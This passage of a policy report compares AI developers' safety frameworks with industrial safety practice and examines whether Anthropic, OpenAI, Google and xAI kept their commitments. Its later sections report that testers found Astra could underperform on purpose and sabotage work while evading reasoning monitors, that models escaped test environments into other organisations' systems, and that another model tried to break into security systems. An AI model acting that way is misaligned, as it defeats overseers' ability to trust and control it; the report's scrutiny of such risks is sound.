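AI developers also differ from mines in who would get hurt. A miner who skips a precaution may die, whereas an AI engineer's mistake mostly endangers strangers. *Co-opting regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2022), as summarised by Basbug and colleagues, found that scientists followed safety rules strictly when people, the environment, their experiments and their relations with colleagues were all at risk, but decided case by case when only some of these were. By analogy, a developer will probably guard its model weights more reliably than it maintains a filter that protects only outsiders,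 because a theft would hurt the company too. The industrial record therefore looks somewhat optimistic as a guide to AI. But the difference may matter less than it seems, because miners filled in their safety cards at home even though their own lives were in danger.

The workforce gives more reason for hope. Miners often stay in the same job, with the same grievances, for decades. AI researchers are highly paid and can usually find another job, and many chose their employer because of its safety aims. They should be less afraid than miners to report a problem and quicker to object to an empty procedure. But those who care most about safety may resign, so a company can lose its best critics even if it never silences anyone.

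Finally, work at AI developers changes much faster, and AI agents now do a large share of it. Eastern's coordinators spent weeks on a single question about drains. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the system in question. The findings about trust don't apply directly to agents, because agents don't resent head office or protect friends on the crew. Agents can also leave a detailed log of their actions, which is better evidence than a safety card. But an agent may satisfy a check without achieving the check's purpose, and a person who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day has the same reason as a hurried miner to tick the box without looking.

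### What can a record without catastrophes prove?

A developer might cite the fact that none of its models has caused a catastrophe as evidence that its framework works. The strength of that evidence depends on how many releases the developer has made. Eastern could have cited a similar record before its inspection.

Suppose that AI developers have made 40 releases without a catastrophe, and that each release carried the same risk, *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 would pass safely is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. If the risk was 1% per release, that chance is 67%, so a clean record is no surprise. The chance falls to 5% when

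*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072, or about 7%.

Researchers commonly reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. By that standard, known as 95% confidence, 40 safe releases rule out a risk above about 7% per release. The actual risk could be far lower, even almost zero, but 40 releases are too few to tell.

| Safe releases in a row | Highest risk per release still compatible with the record |
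|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row also fits Texas City, where operators had overfilled the tower in 14 earlier start-ups without an explosion. If each start-up had carried the same independent risk, that record would still have been compatible with a 19% chance of an explosion per start-up.

A clean record is even less useful for showing that safeguards work. Even if a framework halved the risk from 2% to 1% per release, the chance of 40 safe releases would rise only from 45% to 67%, so an observer who saw a clean record could not confidently tell whether the framework had helped.

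The calculation is probably too optimistic. Models from the same developer may share a weakness, in which case 40 releases count as far fewer than 40 separate trials. Newer models are also more capable, so the safety of earlier ones is limited evidence that the next will be safe. And some harm may take years to appear. Anyone judging a framework therefore has to look at other evidence, such as near misses, whether staff ran the tests on time, and what the company did when a test went badly.

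### Six predictions

If the industrial findings carry over, they should help to predict how AI developers behave. The six predictions below are this report's own inferences from those findings. They were written after many of the AI events that can be used to test them. It is easy to choose predictions that fit known events, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

1. Commitments will give way where they are vague and costly to keep. Chemical firms in Responsible Care could meet a loosely worded pledge with very little effort, and miners under pressure to produce coal dropped the part of the safety card procedure that took time, which was thinking about the job. Vague wording makes this easier because nobody has to break the rule openly. It would count against the prediction if developers abandoned precise, cheap commitments just as often, or repeatedly gave up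 large revenues to honour vague ones.

2. Legal duties will lead developers to write a separate, thinner document for the regulator. This prediction has the weakest industrial support. Some mine managers did the minimum to satisfy head office and otherwise carried on as before, and Blewett and O'Keeffe found that staff often produce paperwork only for an audit. Neither finding involves a company with two published policies. OpenAI and Anthropic already have separate legal documents, so the open question is whether these promise less. The prediction would look wrong if they contained equally strict commitments, or if staff used them to decide whether to release a model.

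3. Written safeguards will lapse in routine work that nobody checks. At Texas City, staff reviewed the hazards of only one trailer out of ten, and nearly all the violations at Eastern were minor. At AI developers, lapses should be more common in internal use, minor updates and contractors' access than in major launches. A random check that found safeguards working equally well in both would be evidence against this.

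4. Staff who distrust their leaders will report fewer problems inside the company. Interviewers found this at the mines, and many workers at two of BP's refineries said that fear of blame kept incidents unreported. Eastern offers partial support, since scientists there kept minor incidents off the record because they feared the consequences. AI staff can also resign or talk to a journalist, so distrust may send their complaints elsewhere. The prediction would fail if distrustful teams filed as many internal reports as trusting teams that did similar work.

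5. Reviews of documents will miss failures of practice. Longford did well in Exxon's review months before the explosion, and Eastern passed its audit although many professors barely knew the system. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer, should therefore find important failures that document reviewers have missed. If they rarely did, that would count against the prediction.

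6. Leaders will build trust when they visibly stop work for safety at a real cost. The main source is the mine manager who shut down a whole operation for safety, and the evidence comes from interviews at a few mines where managers were also doing other things well. In the study by Basbug and colleagues, the university got results merely by threatening to close laboratories, but that shows obedience, not trust. AI staff may also suspect that a delay has another cause, such as a shortage of computing power, so they would need to know why their leaders stopped and what it cost. The prediction would be wrong if staff who knew this trusted their leaders no more than before and were no more willing to raise concerns.

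## Do the frameworks contain commitments that can be broken?

A reader can test two of the six predictions from the documents alone: that developers will drop commitments that are vague and burdensome, and that legal duties will lead them to write a separate, thinner document. Identifying which commitments a developer could break at all is a useful first step.

### Two clauses side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a clear promise about what the company would do if its security fell behind its models. The promise referred to the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing from stealing model weights. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, has a much looser clause about outside advice.

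| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains" |
| When it applies | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs the standard | Whenever OpenAI chooses |
| What would break it | Training the model further without the standard | Nothing |

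Anthropic also explained how it would compare the two models, using a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. An investigator with the training records could therefore check whether the company had kept its word. OpenAI would meet its commitment on consulting experts even if it consulted none.

However, Anthropic's clause took effect only after the company had decided that a model needed the standard, so the company could avoid a pause by deciding that the model did not need it.

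A promise can be firmly worded and still be untestable. OpenAI states in its legal framework that it does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable and gives no figure, so if it releases a model, it has by definition judged the risk acceptable.

A testable promise can also be undemanding. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anyone can check the publication dates, but Anthropic could keep the promise while reporting that its models were dangerous.

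### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve developers that had kept their promise at Seoul to publish one. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk. They adapted their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the most risk it will accept for each kind of harm, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

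A framework got 0% on a criterion the developer did not mention, 25% for sparse coverage, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary coverage. Wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than "we will". The researchers sorted the criteria into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
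|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
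| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The bottom row shows the score a developer would get if it copied the best treatment of each criterion from the twelve frameworks. That score is three times the median of 18%, so most developers could improve their frameworks a great deal by borrowing from the others.

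The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Other industries have had both for decades, and neither requires a scientific advance. By contrast, even the best treatments of risk analysis combined would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

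None of the twelve developers scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk they had not already thought of, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. For models that escape human control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer found a related fault in five earlier frameworks. Developers often wrote as if a test showed everything a model could do, when it shows only the least it can do. A model that fails today may succeed with better tools, or may have hidden its ability. Collman, Rogero and Brewer write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but this criticism does not depend on that view. OpenAI has since addressed it on paper, in a legal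 framework that treats the company's test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Stelling and colleagues describe the scores' limits. A developer could score well for having a threshold even if it is set far too high to catch a dangerous model. Another might score badly because it writes little down, despite taking great care in practice. The scores therefore help identify weak documents, but they do not measure whether staff follow a document or whether following it makes anyone safer.

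The ratings also depend on the choice of criteria, which come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, so developers that think about risk in the same way have an advantage. Three of that group also worked on the ratings. SaferAI had also helped G42, an AI company that came third, to write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Other raters rank developers differently. AI Lab Watch, which assesses much more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

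Some developers have also replaced their frameworks since the ratings were made. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all published new texts in 2026. OpenAI's legal framework now defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This is only part of a risk limit, because the framework doesn't specify how probable such an incident can be before OpenAI must hold a model back. Anthropic, which had the highest score, made the largest change.

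### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

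Both parts weakened before 2026. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed its commitment to plan for a pause. The second version also broadened the exception. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own AI, and press the US government to act.

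If the safeguards were late, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, instead of pausing straight away. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability. Anthropic thought it should rarely need to go this far.

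In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standards for the first time. That same month it changed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who could get access to the systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting around a model's refusals, not theft by a few employees. The argument is plausible, but an outsider can't tell from the text whether the company was correcting the standard or lowering it to something it could meet.

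Anthropic expected more capable models to need ASL-4 security, which would have to protect them from theft by states. It never set out in detail what this security involved.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, a complete rewrite. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. But it turned security against states into a recommendation for the whole industry and dropped the general promise to pause.

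Three things were meant to make up for this. The first was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken one just because it failed to meet it. In April it announced that it had met two goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report. Both are easy to verify, but launching a project is much easier than securing a model's weights.

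The second was the regular Risk Report, in which Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks and must cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

The third was outside review of these reports, which Anthropic must arrange only if a report both omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk and covers a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable". Under the current wording, that means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one associated with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

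Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its own models are safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. The first seems unlikely because competition at the frontier is close, and a single careless competitor would rule out the second.

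Revisions later in 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction, at least in general terms, but it also reduced the number of staff entitled to an unredacted report. Previously everyone with regular clearance could read it, but now the company must share it with at least 200 employees.

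In version 3.4, Anthropic also settled a doubtful case about the "highly capable" threshold. If AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress decline so that the overall pace stays the same, this does not count as a doubling, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway progress. The reasoning is sensible, but the decision makes compulsory outside review less likely.

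### Did Anthropic drop the promise because it was costly?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had helped develop the original idea before joining Anthropic. He explained that under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down while its competitors carried on. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

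The industrial evidence makes this account believable. Miners kept quiet about incidents when they expected punishment, and BP's bonuses gave its refinery workers a reason not to report injuries. An AI developer that must stop work if it finds a danger has a similar incentive not to find one. That incentive matters most when the tests leave room for judgment.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its framework's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out, and that doing so depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

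Crossing this threshold would not have forced a pause, although the timing looks bad. Only higher thresholds could have stopped development. This one required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from a model was low, but they did not show that it was high. Even a laboratory trial had ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, no single company could put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic might need, and RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

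Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics reply that this is the situation the promise was for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Gallagher, whose article draws on monitoring by the watchdog group the Midas Project, points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that frontier models cost billions of dollars to train, and that investors will not put up with safety commitments that reduce their returns, however sincere the founders are.

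Anthropic can answer that its promise always had an exception. But Williams and Freund note that many people had understood the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, but came to prefer it to the alternatives because they had never thought Anthropic would really pause, and because relying on the exception would have encouraged the company to play down the risk it was adding. They still regret losing the promise, since breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny that an alarming Risk Report may not.

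The critics are right that Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of the burden of keeping its promise, since Anthropic says much the same in milder terms. It rewrote the policy before any model had reached the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep. That was more honest than abandoning the promise once a model reached those levels, but it also meant that the promise was never tested.

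The first prediction fits this history fairly well. Anthropic kept precise commitments that cost little, such as having a Responsible Scaling Officer and commissioning a yearly compliance review. It dropped the pause clause, which was very expensive and depended on safeguards Anthropic had never defined. The fit is not perfect, since the clause itself was quite precise and failed because of its cost.

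The old policy did have some effect where its demands could be met. Anthropic says it developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a demanding commitment can change a developer's work if staff believe they can meet it.

### Two documents for one company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as the example. But it wrote a separate document to comply with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, dated December 2025. This framework describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. OpenAI published its own compliance framework in May 2026.

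| Document | Status | Main commitments | Where the company has most discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Maintain current chemical and biological safeguards; publish Risk Reports; commission a yearly compliance review | Roadmap goals can change; delay is compulsory only in two situations |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Required by SB 53 | Assess models against tiers of risk | No binding safeguards for each tier, according to Gallagher |
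| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | How well the safeguards must work |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Required by SB 53; public summary for the EU Code | No release above an acceptable level of risk; yearly review of the framework; published list of changes | What is acceptable, and which safeguards each tier needs |

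The legal documents cover some risks that the voluntary ones do not. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to cyberattacks from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, but its compliance framework covers all three. OpenAI's legal framework includes harmful manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework does not cover, though OpenAI has not yet set any tiers for that risk.

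The voluntary documents are stricter about what happens once a model reaches a threshold. For example, OpenAI's legal framework places a model in Tier 3 for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "Critical" in almost the same way. But "Critical" calls for safeguards during development, whereas Tier 3 triggers no particular safeguard, and OpenAI says only that it will apply "appropriate" ones. The legal framework also applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases.

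OpenAI appears to use its voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, for its most important decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published more than two months after its legal framework, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical abilities "under our Preparedness Framework". The second prediction would look wrong if the legal documents were just as strict as the voluntary ones, or if staff used them to decide on releases. For OpenAI, neither seems to be true. There is less evidence on Anthropic, but Gallagher calls its compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its scaling policy, and Stelling and colleagues chose to rate the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive.

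Companies could have innocent reasons for keeping a separate legal document. Laws define catastrophic risk differently, and a company that operates in California and Europe has to satisfy several definitions. Anthropic says it wants to keep its scaling policy focused on the most important measures instead of filling it with every legal obligation. OpenAI says its two documents together describe its practices, and refers readers of the legal one to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it approves releases. With a single document, cautious lawyers might also have weakened the whole policy, since a company can be fined for breaking its legal framework.

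The other explanation is decoupling, in which a company puts its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

Both explanations can be true, and the effect is the same either way. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the promise was in the company's voluntary policy, so Anthropic did not have to change the framework that California can enforce. A legal duty to follow a framework does little to protect the public if the most important commitments are outside it.

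### Should developers write their own standards?

Anthropic's early policy illustrates the case for flexible wording. When the company relaxed its deadline for evaluations in 2024, it also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53 on similar grounds. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for politicians to choose the best standards, and that the law may be better for not trying to.

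The case for flexible wording is also weaker than its defenders suggest, because some parts of a framework change more slowly than the models do. A developer may need to replace its biology test every few months, but it does not need the same freedom over whether it has an internal auditor or who can stop a release. Governance ratings were the furthest below what was achievable, even though technical change justifies flexible wording least in that area.

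A clearer framework may not bind a company more tightly, either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. The AI Lab Watch article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new version was better organised, but that OpenAI had generally not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The article concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

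Gallagher goes further and argues that self-written rules will converge on the weakest. One plausible mechanism is that several developers, as Stelling and colleagues found, measure the risk from their models against the risk from their competitors' models. If each developer may relax its safeguards when a rival does, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards without breaking a rule. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to do the same.

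The ratings do not show convergence so far. Anthropic's score was four times Cohere's, and a single set of scores cannot show a trend. Anthropic's policy also includes a clause that could help competition raise standards. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime. However, the developers had not copied one another's best commitments when SaferAI rated them, so competition had done little to raise standards.

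Gallagher's alternative comes from accounting. In the United States, an independent board of experts, not the companies being audited, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods for achieving them.

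The comparison with accounting is imperfect, because accountants have had centuries to develop their methods and nobody can yet measure a model's danger with similar confidence. An independent board would often have to guess, as developers do, and it would need access to models and expertise that developers now hold. But it would lose nothing by setting a threshold that developers found inconvenient, and it would not feel the pressure Karnofsky described when a model came close to one.

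Who has to agree before a rule is weakened matters more than how often the rules are revised, because independent authors could revise theirs as often as the developers do. No one outside Anthropic or OpenAI can veto a change to that company's framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its legal framework, directors review the important ones, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update.

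## Have developers done what their frameworks say?

Developers can rewrite their frameworks without anyone else's consent, but outsiders can compare the version in force with what the developer does. Releases are the easiest decisions to check, because they have a date and usually come with a safety report, called a system card. Most allegations that a developer released a model in breach of its framework come from the Midas Project, the watchdog group whose monitoring Gallagher draws on. The group exists to catch such breaches, so its claims need checking against the companies' own statements.

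### OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to guard against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

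OpenAI replied that it didn't need them because the clause applied only to a model that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had found no such autonomy in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model.

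The system card gives the complaint some support. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The clause seemed clear to several outsiders who read the framework, including Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

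OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out a harmful plan. But that is a reason to write the condition into the framework, and OpenAI announced it only when it released the model. The condition was also hard to test because OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests, although one of its earlier, less advanced models had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

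In its later legal framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. In February, however, it let its uncertainty about autonomy count in favour of release. The evidence points to a breach, but nobody with authority has ruled on it. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released, and California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the state was investigating.

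### Risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

The Midas Project's second complaint about OpenAI concerns the legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. The framework sets three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had not named a tier for any model released since. Those releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had rated them under its Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

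OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with the law, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach.

The legal framework commits OpenAI to less than the complaint suggests. OpenAI promises to review the tiers when it decides whether to accept a model's risk, and to publish "details" of its assessments when the model launches. It does not promise to publish the tier. It uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. If OpenAI published its test results but kept the tier internal, it could reasonably claim to have met its commitments.

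However, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has used the tiers. This matters most for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so a rating under it can't replace the missing tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra contains plenty of evidence about loss of control. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

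Under the legal framework, a model is in Tier 2 for loss of control if it can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its reasoning, and does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks. It is reasonable to ask whether Astra meets this definition, but OpenAI did not publish an answer. The allegation that OpenAI broke its promise is doubtful, given the wording. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI published the definition and the test results without the judgement that the tiers exist to produce.

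### Google's upgrade and xAI's honesty limit

The dispute at Google is about when an upgrade needs new tests. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. As Gallagher quotes it, Google's framework called for evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

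When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suggests that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the public had access to an unannounced model for a week.

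That is an inference from the timing. Extra thinking time can greatly raise a score without any change to the underlying model. But a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance on any ordinary reading, whichever model produced it, so the clause seems to have required new evaluations. The clause as quoted does not require publication, so Google met it if it ran the evaluations, as its spokesperson eventually said, but nobody outside Google can check whether it did.

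A similar release would be easier for Google to defend under its current framework, which gives the company more discretion to decide whether an upgrade needs the full assessment.

xAI's case is simpler, because its framework contained a number. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

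Like OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI defended a release by citing a condition that critics could not find in the rule. A company may well discover that it has written a rule too broadly, but xAI could have added an exception for coding models the week before the release. No law yet required xAI to follow its framework, because SB 53 did not take effect until the following January.

This case only half fits the first prediction, that commitments will fail where they are vague and costly to keep. Holding back a finished product is costly, but xAI's limit was about as precise as a commitment can be, and it lasted a week. Cost may therefore matter more than vagueness. Because the limit was precise, outsiders could tell from the published score alone that xAI had exceeded it.

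### What OpenAI stopped before it released Astra

OpenAI also provides the best evidence that a framework can slow a company down. On 6 August 2026 its staff concluded they could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns.

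OpenAI was already dealing with an emergency. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describe a series of incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments or into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's incident, in July, led to the first of the steps below. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

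| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet; stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra tasks |
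| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level |
| 3 September | Released Astra, but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers |

In those weeks, OpenAI isolated the computers on which models run untrusted code, encrypted the saved copies of Astra, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the runs it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

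Other changes affected the model that customers received. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both tests were run without some of the models' usual safeguards. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

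### Did the framework cause the delay?

OpenAI says that it has at least partly followed its Preparedness Framework. It told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This matches the framework's rule for "Critical" models. In a later policy statement, OpenAI repeated that the framework obliges it to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot make safe enough. The restrictions of 7 August are what one would hope to see from a working framework, because staff ran the tests, reached an unwelcome conclusion and stopped some of the work within a day.

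The two-week halt in training is harder to credit to the framework. OpenAI dates the halt from the July incident, and attributes its general slowdown to both that incident and the Astra results. It also said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". So some of the caution was a response to a frightening incident, and OpenAI might have shown it without any framework.

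The company was also under outside pressure. On 4 August, three days before the Astra announcement, a group of state attorneys general demanded an immediate and significant response to the July incident in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They warned that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, and quoted reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. An outsider can't separate the effect of this letter from that of the threshold.

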